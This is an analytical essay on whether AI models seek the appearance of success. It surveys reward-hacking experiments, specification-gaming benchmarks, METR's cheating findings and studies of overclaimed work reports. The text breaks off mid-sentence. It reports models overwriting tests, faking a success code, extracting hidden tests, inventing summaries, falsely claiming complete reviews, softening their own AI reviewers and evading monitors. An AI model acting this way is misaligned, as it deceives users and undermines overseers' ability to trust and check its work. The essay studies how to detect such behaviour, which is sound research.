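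The third premise is weakest for language models, because they learn a lot about rewards, graders and exams in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts. A thought such as "the grader probably only opens the final file" can occur early in reinforcement learning, and reward can strengthen it like any other. The argument's author has since accepted this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it.

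The reply to the selection objection is also weaker when the grader is faulty, because it depends on the assumption that doing the task well earns reward. In the earlier example with a faulty test, an agent that cares only about correct code scores lower than one that follows the grader. But the higher-scoring agent could have a general interest in the score or only a habit of adding a line for tests that look wrong, and the faulty grader doesn't favor one over the other.

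So being trained on reward doesn't show that a model pursues reward, or rule it out. The argument has less force against appearance-seeking. A tidying robot doesn't need to think about reward, but anyone who writes a report has to consider how it will read. A model that writes reports is therefore probably processing appearances when the score arrives, even if it never thinks about the score, and reward can strengthen that processing directly.

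### Apparent success and its neighbours

Work is apparently successful if the person or program judging it would conclude, from what they look at, that the task is done. In training, apparent success usually goes together with several other things a model might seek. *Fitness-Seekers* sorts these by their place in a causal chain. A model's actions affect its reward, the reward determines which behaviour training reinforces, and reinforcement and selection determine which behaviour survives into the deployed product. A fitness-seeker wants deployment, or something just before it in the chain, for its own sake. A schemer wants something beyond deployment, such as long-term power, and performs well as a means to it.

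Every training task strengthens a fitness-seeker's single goal, as it would any general pattern. It strengthens a schemer's goal too, but a schemer also needs the thought "only perform well as long as this serves my plan". That thought may weaken if the model never uses it during training. Greenblatt regards appearance-seeking as similar to fitness-seeking, except that the model seeks apparent success at the task instead of reward or deployment.

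Good work can succeed without looking successful. Suppose an agent repairs a data pipeline correctly, but the manager's dashboard updates only on Mondays and still shows the old totals. An agent that seeks real success would leave the dashboard alone and explain the delay, while an appearance-seeker would type in the new totals by hand.

*Fitness-Seekers* describes a case in which a model can get high reward without appearing to succeed. A bug lets the model overwrite the number that training uses as its reward, but its tests still fail and the logged score stays low. A model that seeks reward in this sense would overwrite the number, but an appearance-seeker would have no reason to, because anyone who looked at the work would still see a failure.

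An agent can win approval by openly admitting failure. If a manager asks for something impossible and the agent tells her so, the task remains visibly undone, but she may be grateful and give the agent top marks. An agent that wanted approval might therefore admit the failure, while an appearance-seeking agent would be more inclined to hand in something that resembled what she asked for.

A model that seeks deployment can have a reason to look bad. Suppose a developer announces that it won't release any model that can pass a certain hacking test. A model that seeks deployment would fail on purpose, while one that seeks the look of success would still pass or appear to pass.

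*Fitness-Seekers* discusses a more general way to tell some of these apart, called the "honest test". The developer truthfully offers a model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developer may then not deploy it. A model that wants deployment should keep hiding its motive. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the model may have good reason not to. The test also seems poorly suited to detecting appearance-seeking, because it includes no task at which the model could try to look successful.

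How long the look has to last makes a difference too. *Fitness-Seekers* raises a similar question about reward, since training reinforces each action according to its return:

- G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misleading report gets a reward of 1 at once and a reward of −2 when an audit exposes it ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3, so the report is rewarded overall, but with γ = 0.99, the return is 1 − 2 × 0.90 = −0.8, so it is penalized. Often the only reward comes at the end of the task, so nothing discovered afterwards affects the return.

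An appearance-seeker from that kind of training might care only about how its work looks when it hands the work over. *Fitness-Seekers* also mentions one with a longer-term aim, an AI that wants above all for developers never to notice anything they would want to fix. This second kind would be much harder to find than the first, which would repeatedly fail audits.

### Measuring the gap between look and substance

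One way to measure how far the look of success exceeds the substance is to score the same work twice. The gameable score, A, is based on what a typical user would look at, and the robust score, S, is based on an examination of the work itself. The gap is A − S.

Suppose a program sorts messages into spam and genuine mail using a prompt that contains a few examples. It gets 15 of 20 test messages right, or 75%, and an assistant has to improve the prompt by adding examples. If the assistant adds the five messages the program got wrong, with the correct labels, the test score may rise to 100% while the score on fresh messages stays at 75%, a gap of 25 points. If the assistant writes good new examples instead, both scores might rise to 85%, leaving no gap.

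In 2026, a developer ran a small test of this pattern after a coding assistant had done much the same to a real spam classifier. The developer gave each of four models the prompt, the labelled test set and a request for about ten more diverse examples, unlike the existing ones. The developer then told each model that some of its examples looked identical to test cases and asked for genuinely new ones. Each model went through this exchange 20 times.

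| Model | Runs that copied test items | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 80 runs, 26 copied test items, and only two of those disclosed it. The test counted copies and didn't run the resulting classifiers, so it doesn't measure the size of any gap. It may also have missed milder forms. Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a message word for word, but it imitated the test set's templates, which could also inflate the score a little. The test covered only one task, and its models weren't the newest even then.

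Suppose the developer had measured the gap and it was large. Part of it might come from the scorers, since the fresh messages could be harder. Scoring an honest person's prompt on both sets would show how much to subtract. The remainder would have several possible explanations. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* names two that apply to hard-to-check work in general. A model may have few useful habits for such work, because training gave it little feedback there, or it may not try very hard. A fitness-seeker would typically guess how someone might check the work and try to do well on that check. But low effort could be the best policy even for a fitness-seeker if training penalised length and nobody checked closely, so signs of laziness wouldn't show which explanation is right.

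In the spam test, the request included the labelled messages, and the user wanted a higher score. Three kinds of model would copy those messages. A mistaken model might not realise that copying them makes the score meaningless, a trick-using model might have learned that test data in a prompt raises scores, and an appearance-seeking model might have worked out that this user would look only at the percentage.

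The replies after the complaint look more damning, but models seem to commonly go along with what the user has just said, whatever the facts. In one run, the model told the user she was absolutely right and announced ten "genuinely new" examples, above a block that still consisted of test messages. That claim was false and made the work look better, but "genuinely new" was the user's own phrase. When the developer sent the same complaint to the models that hadn't copied anything, none objected in any of their 40 runs. Sonnet tended to agree and criticise its own examples, while GPT-5 tended to just replace them.

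A model can also seek the look of success without leaving a gap between apparent and actual success, because doing the job is sometimes the easiest way to look successful. Writing ten new spam messages is easy for a strong model, so the zeros for GPT-5 and Sonnet are little evidence of what either would do on a task it found hard.

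## Consistency across tasks

Testing a model on one kind of task, such as the spam classifier, can't distinguish a trick specific to that task from a general tendency to seek the appearance of success. Testing it on many different kinds of task might. A general tendency should show up wherever the real task is hard and a convincing substitute is available, whereas a set of tricks should show up only where one of them applies.

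Philosophers apply much the same criterion to people. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, holds that evidence for a trait such as courage must come from widely different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains his distinction between stable behaviour, which recurs in similar situations, and consistent behaviour, which also appears in unlike ones. Eating moderately at restaurants every week shows stable temperance, but consistency also requires drinking moderately and eating moderately when alone. Running a model a hundred times on the same coding task measures only stability.

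Doris thinks most people have "local" traits, which are stable but narrow. A collection of these traits is the human counterpart of a set of tricks. In a 1972 experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, while only 1 of 25 who had found nothing did. Later researchers had trouble replicating this result, but it illustrates what he means. Someone could be reliably helpful after finding a dime and reliably unhelpful otherwise, and "compassionate" would be a poor description of her.

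The criterion should be that apparent success recurs across tasks, reached by whatever means suit each one. Suppose the retailer gives its agents three more jobs: translating a supplier's contract, counting stock from photographs and booking a venue that turns out to be full. The trick-using agent finds no expected number to edit, so it does what it can and admits what it couldn't do. The appearance-seeking agent hides its difficulty with the hard clauses, invents plausible counts and presents its booking request as a confirmation. The feature-copying agent is also consistent, because it sends its summary of ticked-off items after every job, but a single response that recurs everywhere may be only a habit.

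### Two models trained to cheat

In 2026, two researchers whom Greenblatt mentored looked for this kind of consistency in two models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They had trained both with reinforcement learning on a large collection of coding tasks whose graders could be exploited. Some tasks came from public sets such as SWE-bench, which is based on real software bugs, and the researchers wrote others themselves.

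Earlier experiments of this kind typically offered one to three hacks that worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them. The researchers wanted their models to learn something broader, so they used tasks that called for more than a handful of strategies, and some of the hacks required the model to attend to the particular problem. Nobody told the models that hacks existed.

This plan partly failed with GPT-OSS. One set of tasks had many tests that the model couldn't overwrite or special-case, and the researchers expected it to reason its way around them. Instead, it learned to bypass them all by replacing bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always returned the success code.

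Both models learned to cheat often. Between them, they overwrote tests, returned expected answers they had found in files, computed results before a timer started, and created objects that compare as equal to anything. Kimi learned less of this behavior than the other model. It had a weaker tendency to hack at the start, the researchers struggled to find good training settings for it, and it never found a hack on one set of tasks.

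Some of the cheating carried over to tasks outside the training. The researchers tested the models on School of Reward Hacks (mostly harmless tasks with gameable scoring), ImpossibleBench (coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions), a chess game in which a player could beat a strong program by cheating, and several tasks of their own. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often.

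In another new task, a model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more and more as training went on, mostly by a method the researchers hadn't expected. It did long calculations in advance and reused the results while the clock ran. Computing answers before a timer starts was also one of the hacks from training. The example therefore shows the model using a familiar hack in a new task, which is weaker evidence of a general tendency than inventing a new hack would be.

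On other tasks, the models did much worse than the researchers expected. The researchers had predicted success every time on some of them, including one that resembled part of the training, but the models seemed unable to find the exploit. In a maze task, a model could have searched the file system, found the file that calculated its reward and seen that it was easy to game. The model did game the file the few times it found it, but it often didn't look very hard. In a number-guessing task, both models took the best-rewarded action when they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Transcripts showed models trying the first exploit they thought of and then stopping. Sometimes they had misunderstood what would earn the reward.

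The researchers concluded from this that the models had learned a set of transferable strategies. They argued that a general drive for reward would have produced "fairly even gains" wherever a reward could be gamed.

The training had almost no effect on behaviour where there was no score to gain. The researchers ran six tests that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used to look for wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, helping malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Both models scored close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers also told the models during training that reward hacking was terrible and that they must never do it. Hacking fell but soon returned to its earlier level, and scores on the tests for wider misbehaviour hardly changed.

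This result is surprising if one expects cheating to make a model generally malicious. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that effect in Anthropic's models, and both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour instead. But the result has little bearing on appearance-seeking, because there is no particular reason to expect a model disposed to make its work look finished to sabotage anything or help a criminal.

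### What uneven gains can mean

The expectation of even gains is too strong as it stands, because a model has to notice a way of faking success before it can use it. Let n be the chance that the model notices a hack and u the chance that it uses one it has noticed. If it can always carry out the hack, it cheats at a rate of n × u. The invented figures below describe two models that notice hacks equally often.

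| Task | Notices an opening | Model A uses it | A's cheating rate | Model B uses it | B's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 72% |
| Maze | 5% | 80% | 4% | 80% | 4% |
| Research summary | 50% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Model A is equally inclined to cheat on every task, yet its cheating rates range from 4% to 72%. Its low rate in the maze does not distinguish it from model B, but the research summary does, because there model B notices the opportunity to cheat half the time and never uses it.

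In the maze and number-guessing tasks, the trained models seem to have had a low n and a high u, which fits a general tendency combined with poor exploration. But a model may have opened the reward file mainly on runs when it was already looking for an exploit, which would make u look higher than it is. And n depends partly on motive, since someone who badly wants to pass an exam usually finds out how it is marked. The models' failure to explore is therefore some evidence against a strong drive. The slight length penalty in training weakens that evidence, because it may have taught the models to stop early. Putting the reward function in the prompt of every task would make n close to 1 throughout, so any remaining unevenness between tasks would be harder to attribute to poor exploration.

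The researchers also concede that they may have trained too little or on too narrow a range of tasks. This limits the study's conclusions about training more than its conclusions about these two models, which lack a general drive even if a longer run would have produced one.

Almost all the training tasks involved software, and the models hacked much more on software tasks than on others. A tendency confined to software could still be a narrow disposition, and it could do a lot of damage in a company that uses models mainly for programming. The tendency may also extend beyond software, since hacking increased on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks too.

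Most of these tests count attempts to game a score, which isn't always the same as trying to look successful. In the maze, a model that cares how its work looks has little reason to hunt for a reward file if it expects people to judge it by the route it took. The researchers call their results consistent with models that learned to seek apparent success on tasks similar to those in training. The study is better evidence against a general pursuit of reward than against appearance-seeking. Its description of a wide toolkit with "some light drive" to use it seems about right.

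### Commercial and open models in eight settings

Those models had learned to cheat in an experiment designed to teach it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models as companies had released them, in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. The paper counted an action as gaming if it scored highly and the model's developers or users didn't intend it.

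| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link more often from rude customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a rival email assistant, more often than one about a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
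| Programming, easy and hard | Passing every test, including one that demands a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, two versions | Choosing a wrong or misaligned answer because it earns more |

Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In one data-entry run, Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the right length.

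They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reasoning training, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. In every pair, the trained model gamed more, by 32% to 170% over the starting model's rate. The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the reasoning of two other trained models in the comparison. Averaged over the pairs, gaming increased in all but one of the settings. Much of the training used mathematics and coding problems, so the spread to customer service and sales looks more like a general tendency than any result from the maze does.

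The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. These are relative increases, so the difference in percentage points depends on the starting rates. If coding had started at 5% and the other settings at 30%, the new rates would be about 20% and 43%, gains of 15 and 13 percentage points. With equal starting rates, the coding gain would be seven times as large. Improved ability accounts for some of the increase, because the untrained models had trouble getting far enough to cheat in complicated settings such as data entry.

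Low rates in customer service and email also need some caution, because chance alone can produce them. The customer service score is how much more often the model withholds the link from rude customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences counted as zero. A model that treats both groups alike will sometimes withhold the link more often from rude customers by chance, which raises its score, but a chance difference in the other direction can't lower the score below zero. The email score works the same way.

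What reduced gaming varied by setting and by model, which suggests that the eight settings don't all measure one thing. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the relevant exploit, gaming fell to nearly nothing in the sales setting but fell much less in programming. More reasoning effort made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to record invalid sales, but made the Claude models less likely to do so. A single tendency could produce this pattern if other habits interfered with it differently in each setting, but a mixture of local causes explains it more simply.

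### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued about similar evidence for almost a century. In a study published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in various situations. A child's honesty in one situation correlated only weakly, at around 0.2, with the same child's honesty in another. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed personality research and argued that such correlations seldom exceeded 0.3 to 0.4, and that the idea of broad dispositions was untenable. He later said that some psychologists had wrongly taken him to deny that personality exists.

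Seymour Epstein replied that the right comparison is between averages over many occasions, not between single acts. Averages are much more consistent, for the same reason that a fifty-question exam ranks students better than a one-question exam. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement.

Suppose a child's score on test i is Xᵢ = T + eᵢ, where T is whatever the tests have in common and eᵢ is specific to that test and unrelated to the rest. If each score has a variance of 1 and any two tests correlate at r, then T has variance r and each eᵢ has variance 1 − r. Averaging k tests leaves T alone but reduces the variance of the specific part to (1 − r)/k. The share of the average's variance that comes from T, known as its reliability, is

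- R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.23, which is close to Hartshorne and May's result, ten tests give 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75.

| Number of tests | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

A reliability of 0.75 means that the average over ten tests should correlate at 0.75 with the average over ten others of the same kind. The correlation between a ten-test average and one new test is lower. It is r/√(r + (1 − r)/k), where r is the correlation between two single tests and k is the number of tests averaged. Here it is about 0.42, so the average accounts for only about 17% of the variation in what children do on the new test. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. Children differed in honesty consistently enough to be ranked over many occasions, but a teacher could not use that ranking to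 predict with much accuracy whether a particular child would cheat on a given day.

The same arithmetic applies to models. A weak correlation between tasks doesn't rule out a common tendency, and a single striking failure or clean result is a poor guide to it. But a correlation requires a group whose members differ. If every child had cheated on every test, cheating would have been as general as possible, but there would have been no differences to correlate. For a single model, the natural substitute is to compare it with its untrained version on each task, as both 2026 studies do.

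Chance also matters less for models. A child can take a test only a few times before working out what it is for, so luck lowers the correlations. A researcher can run a model from the same starting state a thousand times on each task and remove nearly all of the luck. Any remaining unevenness reflects real differences between tasks. But repeated runs don't increase k, and neither do tasks that share an exploit. A hundred coding tasks that can all be passed with the dummy version of bash are closer to one test than to a hundred, because their specific parts are related.

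Some replies to Doris also apply to AI models. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that people who gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks in the famous obedience experiments may have been compassionate but more strongly disposed to obey. Similarly, a model's habit of admitting mistakes when asked could outweigh its appearance-seeking in conversation but not in long unattended jobs. Rachana Kamtekar argues that behaviour which looks inconsistent to an observer can make sense given the person's own values and plans. The models that misunderstood what would earn reward may be an example. A model that tries to look successful but misjudges its audience will score zero on a test that counts only successful hacks, so researchers should also count failed attempts, using a definition they fixed in advance.

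### How much unevenness is too much

Very uneven cheating rates are compatible with a real disposition if the low ones come from tasks where the model doesn't notice an opening, can't exploit it, or has a stronger habit that gets in the way. The disposition is harder to attribute if there is a whole kind of task on which the model sees how to look successful, is able to do it, and regularly admits failure instead. One such exception might only mean that the disposition is narrower. If there were many, the best description of the model would be a list of the places where it cheats. Doris recommends this kind of description for people, and points out that a reasonably complete list of someone's local traits would predict their behaviour quite well. For a model, the list would be of little use on a new kind of task.

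Even perfect consistency could be explained without a general tendency. The T in the formula is whatever the tests have in common, which could be a flaw in the grading. Suppose a company uses one reward model for coding, research and correspondence, and this reward model gives extra points for a confident tone. The score for every task x is then V(x, y) = V*(x, y) + b·c(y), where c(y) measures how confident output y sounds and b sets the size of the bonus. Training will favour confident reports on every task, including reports of failed work. A researcher who tests the model on fifty kinds of task will find overstatement in all of them, and the average will be extremely reliable. But the model may have learned only one habit, as the feature-copying agent did.

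Gaming on different tests can also have a shared cause other than appearance-seeking. In the sales setting, the instructions call reaching the quota the model's "top priority" and say only to "avoid" large discounts. One of the multiple-choice settings identifies the wrong answer that will score best. A model that takes whatever objective it is given literally would game both without caring how its work looks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most of them at least one model has a low rate of gaming, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to find.

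Adding more tasks helps only if the suspected habit makes the work look worse in some of them. For example, if the suspected habit is leaving out doubts, one task could be writing for a manager who has said she distrusts any report without them.

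## Sensitivity to whether and how the work is checked

If every task has the same weakness in its grading, adding more kinds of task won't separate a habit from a general tendency. Another approach is to keep the task the same and change how the work is checked. An agent that produces whatever looks like success to its judge should work differently when the judge checks something else, while an agent acting out of habit should work as before.

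Checking can vary in whether anyone looks at the work, how closely, and at which parts. Suppose the manager with the broken data pipeline says that she won't check anything this time and will rely on the agent's report. The mistaken agent does what it did before, because it believes its repair worked. So does the feature-copying agent, which sends its summary with the items ticked off whether or not anyone will compare it with the data. The trick-using agent changes the expected number if the automatic check is still running. The appearance-seeking agent now needs only a reassuring report, so it doesn't fill in the dashboard.

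Suppose the agent has invented figures for four of the company's 20 offices, and the manager plans to compare some offices' records with their books. If she picks offices at random, she has a 20% chance of finding an invented figure by checking one office and about a 72% chance by checking five. The appearance-seeking agent should invent less as she checks more offices. If she names the offices in advance, it should do the real work for those offices. The mistaken and feature-copying agents would do the same work in each case, and the trick-using agent would respond only to a kind of check it has a trick for.

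Work that gets worse where checking is weak, but looks as good as ever, suggests that the agent is appearance-seeking. If the work also looks worse, the agent may simply be saving effort and being open about it.

### What Greenblatt noticed

Greenblatt's observations in his essay for Redwood Research fit part of this pattern. The problems were most common on large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks and on the trickier parts of each task. He guesses that reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for leaving out parts that might fail obviously and for not mentioning the omission. With less confidence, he reports that the models were reluctant to test a whole program from start to finish, even when he asked, and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. Such tests look careful but are less likely to reveal a fault, though he thinks the models chose them probably partly because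 of poor judgement about software testing.

When asked, the models readily admitted unfinished work and also faults they hadn't mentioned. In one case, a model had built a set of multi-step questions that contained the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the fault immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

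These admissions count against a strong kind of appearance-seeking, in which the model would keep up the appearance when questioned. They are compatible with a weaker kind, in which the model shapes its report for readers who don't ask. Training may also have taught the models to answer direct questions honestly, whatever else it taught them. The admissions also had limits, because one agent sometimes made a clearly false claim about its work. Greenblatt had set it up so that it could stop only after printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, and it sometimes printed the statement when this wasn't true.

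The models yielded more readily to a human's hint than to an AI reviewer. When they launched their own AI reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to much gentler reviews. Greenblatt tentatively attributes these instructions to a general tendency to play down problems. Of the behaviors he describes, giving such instructions comes closest to weakening the check instead of improving the work.

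All this comes from ordinary use, where several things vary at once. The skipping tended to begin after a model had done a lot of work and was nearing the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. A model that stops because it is running out of context will leave parts undone regardless of who will check them, although that wouldn't explain why it fails to mention them.

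### Tests the model can see

Software tests let researchers vary the checking more precisely. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any program that passed had cheated.

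On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value in the tests was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated in only 2.9%. When the researchers hid the SWE-bench tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. This read-only access didn't stop models from writing code that detected a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it.

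A model can hardly satisfy a wrong test that it can't see, so trick-using and appearance-seeking agents would both fail it. The fall to nearly zero therefore doesn't show that the models became more honest.

Zhong and colleagues tested a more informative change, which left the tests visible but let the models end a task by flagging it for a person. In the version with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without it, a model that submitted a failing solution got a report of the failure and another turn. GPT-5 and o3 seem to have cheated largely because the set-up gave them no accepted way to stop. A model determined to look successful would have less reason to flag a task and leave it undone, unless it thought flagging would count as success.

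Zhong and colleagues also found that AI monitors often miss cheating on complicated work. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made its code match a wrong test, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility". The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Either way, if AI graders in training accepted explanations as easily, models could have learned that giving one helps their work pass.

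### Cheating on scored tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models such as o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. In one case that Zhong and colleagues mention, a model replaced the function that tells the time to trick the scoring program. This works only if a model can interfere with the code that scores it.

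In a one-week project that BlueDot published, a participant tried to reproduce METR's observation on one of these tasks, using an AI judge to detect cheating. The judge found that o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions, which said that it had to train a model and couldn't copy a reference one, didn't reduce the cheating. With an added warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, the judge found cheating in only three runs out of ten. If the warning had no effect, all seven honest runs would fall in the warned group by chance only about once in 650 times, so it probably had an effect. But the warned model may have cheated in ways the judge missed.

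In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
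|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In both cases, the model worked to find out what the check was, which is closer to appearance-seeking than satisfying a test it could already see would be. But finding hidden tests may also be a trick it learned in training. METR also warns that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

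Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI found the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in only about one in 400 real coding tasks. We can learn little about whether the model cheats more when it is scored by comparing this result with METR's, because OpenAI counted seriously unwanted actions, such as uploading sensitive data or making up research results, while METR counted exploits and broken rules. The tasks also differed in difficulty.

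### Hard to check, or just hard

Work that is hard to check is often also harder to do, so a mistaken agent would make more mistakes in it and find fewer of them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. On average, they checked a finished solution 99.5% of the time. Many wrong solutions survived these checks, and when a check did expose an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time. An agent uses its own tests to remove the faults that are easy to find, so the remaining faults would be concentrated in the parts that are hard to test even if the agent were honestly doing its best.

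*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes an example of how innocent such a fault can be. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. The tests didn't check where the work was uploaded. In the study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work achieved, and many of these overstatements could have arisen in this way.

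*SpecBench* (2026) found that strong and weak models both scored almost perfectly on the tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as ability increased, but remained even in the strongest models. This is the expected difference between appearance and substance, but it can be explained without assuming much of a motive. The visible tests mostly examined features one at a time, so a weaker model could pass them without building a structure in which the features worked together. Hidden tests can miss faults too. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem.

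Difficulty doesn't always increase cheating. METR has found more cheating on its hardest tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. They suggest that a model needs longer to understand the code in a difficult project, even just to cheat. An experiment on checking has to hold difficulty constant, because nobody can predict whether difficulty will raise or lower the rate of cheating.

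### Saving effort and saying so

Even when difficulty is held constant, an agent can have good reasons to work harder on what someone will check. If an accountant knows that a client is about to present one set of figures to a bank, she may sensibly spend the afternoon on those and leave the rest until next week. She is honest if she tells the client which figures she hasn't checked. So what an agent discloses about the work it skipped is as important as how much it skipped.

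Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured disclosure directly. They asked 12 models to review collections of files and report the scope of the review. One task, for example, was a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted within every model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the model had received even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of the runs, the model left at least one file completely unread. It admitted the gap in 19.6% of these incomplete runs, failed to disclose it in 27.5%, and claimed a complete review in 52.8%.

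The models differed a good deal in how they reported incomplete work.

| Model (100 runs each) | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The difficulty of the work can't explain a false claim to have read a file, because the record of what the model opened was in its own context. Nor can an honest decision to read less. But a model may lose track of what it has read, especially when it hands part of the job to other agents, or it may have a habit of ending every review by saying that it covered everything. False claims of a complete review were about as common in runs that had seen under a tenth of the material as in runs that had seen almost all of it. This fits a fixed habit rather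 well, since an agent worried about detection would probably be more careful after reading so little. Smyth and colleagues didn't vary whether anyone would check, which might have helped distinguish such a habit from concern about detection.

Disclosure also makes a practical difference. The researchers planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking.

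Honest mistakes tend to make an agent's work look better than it is, so a pattern of flattering errors doesn't by itself show appearance-seeking. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will usually keep working, whereas one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded stops and writes its report. This could explain the pattern in *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

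### Why a model might behave better when watched

A model may recognise a test and assume that someone will examine all its work, even if told otherwise. An appearance-seeking model would then do all the work properly, and the experiment would show no difference between checked and unchecked parts. This possibility makes a null result harder to interpret than a positive one.

Mentioning observation to a model might also change its style without changing the quality of its work. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had groups of GPT-5.2 agents debate whether AI is conscious. The variety of the agents' vocabulary rose over a debate by 24.9% when they were told that university researchers were monitoring them, 22.2% when the monitor was an AI system, and 20.6% when nobody was monitoring. None of the differences between these increases was statistically significant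 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study offers little support for the idea that models treat human and AI judges differently.

Even a large difference between watched and unwatched behaviour doesn't reveal the model's motive. In one setting in *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 35 percentage points in a control model and only 10 in the model under study. They attributed most of the control model's compliance under monitoring to rule-following.

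### Announcing the check at random

A better experiment would change only the announcement about checking. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to reconcile the records of 20 offices with their books. Researchers divide the offices into two groups of ten that are equally hard to reconcile. Before each run, they toss a coin to choose a group, and the manager tells the agent that she will check every record in that group before signing off. She does so, and the researchers later examine both groups.

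For each group, let D be the share of offices the agent really reconciled and P the share its report presents as reconciled. The overstatement is P − D. The effect of leaving a group unchecked is

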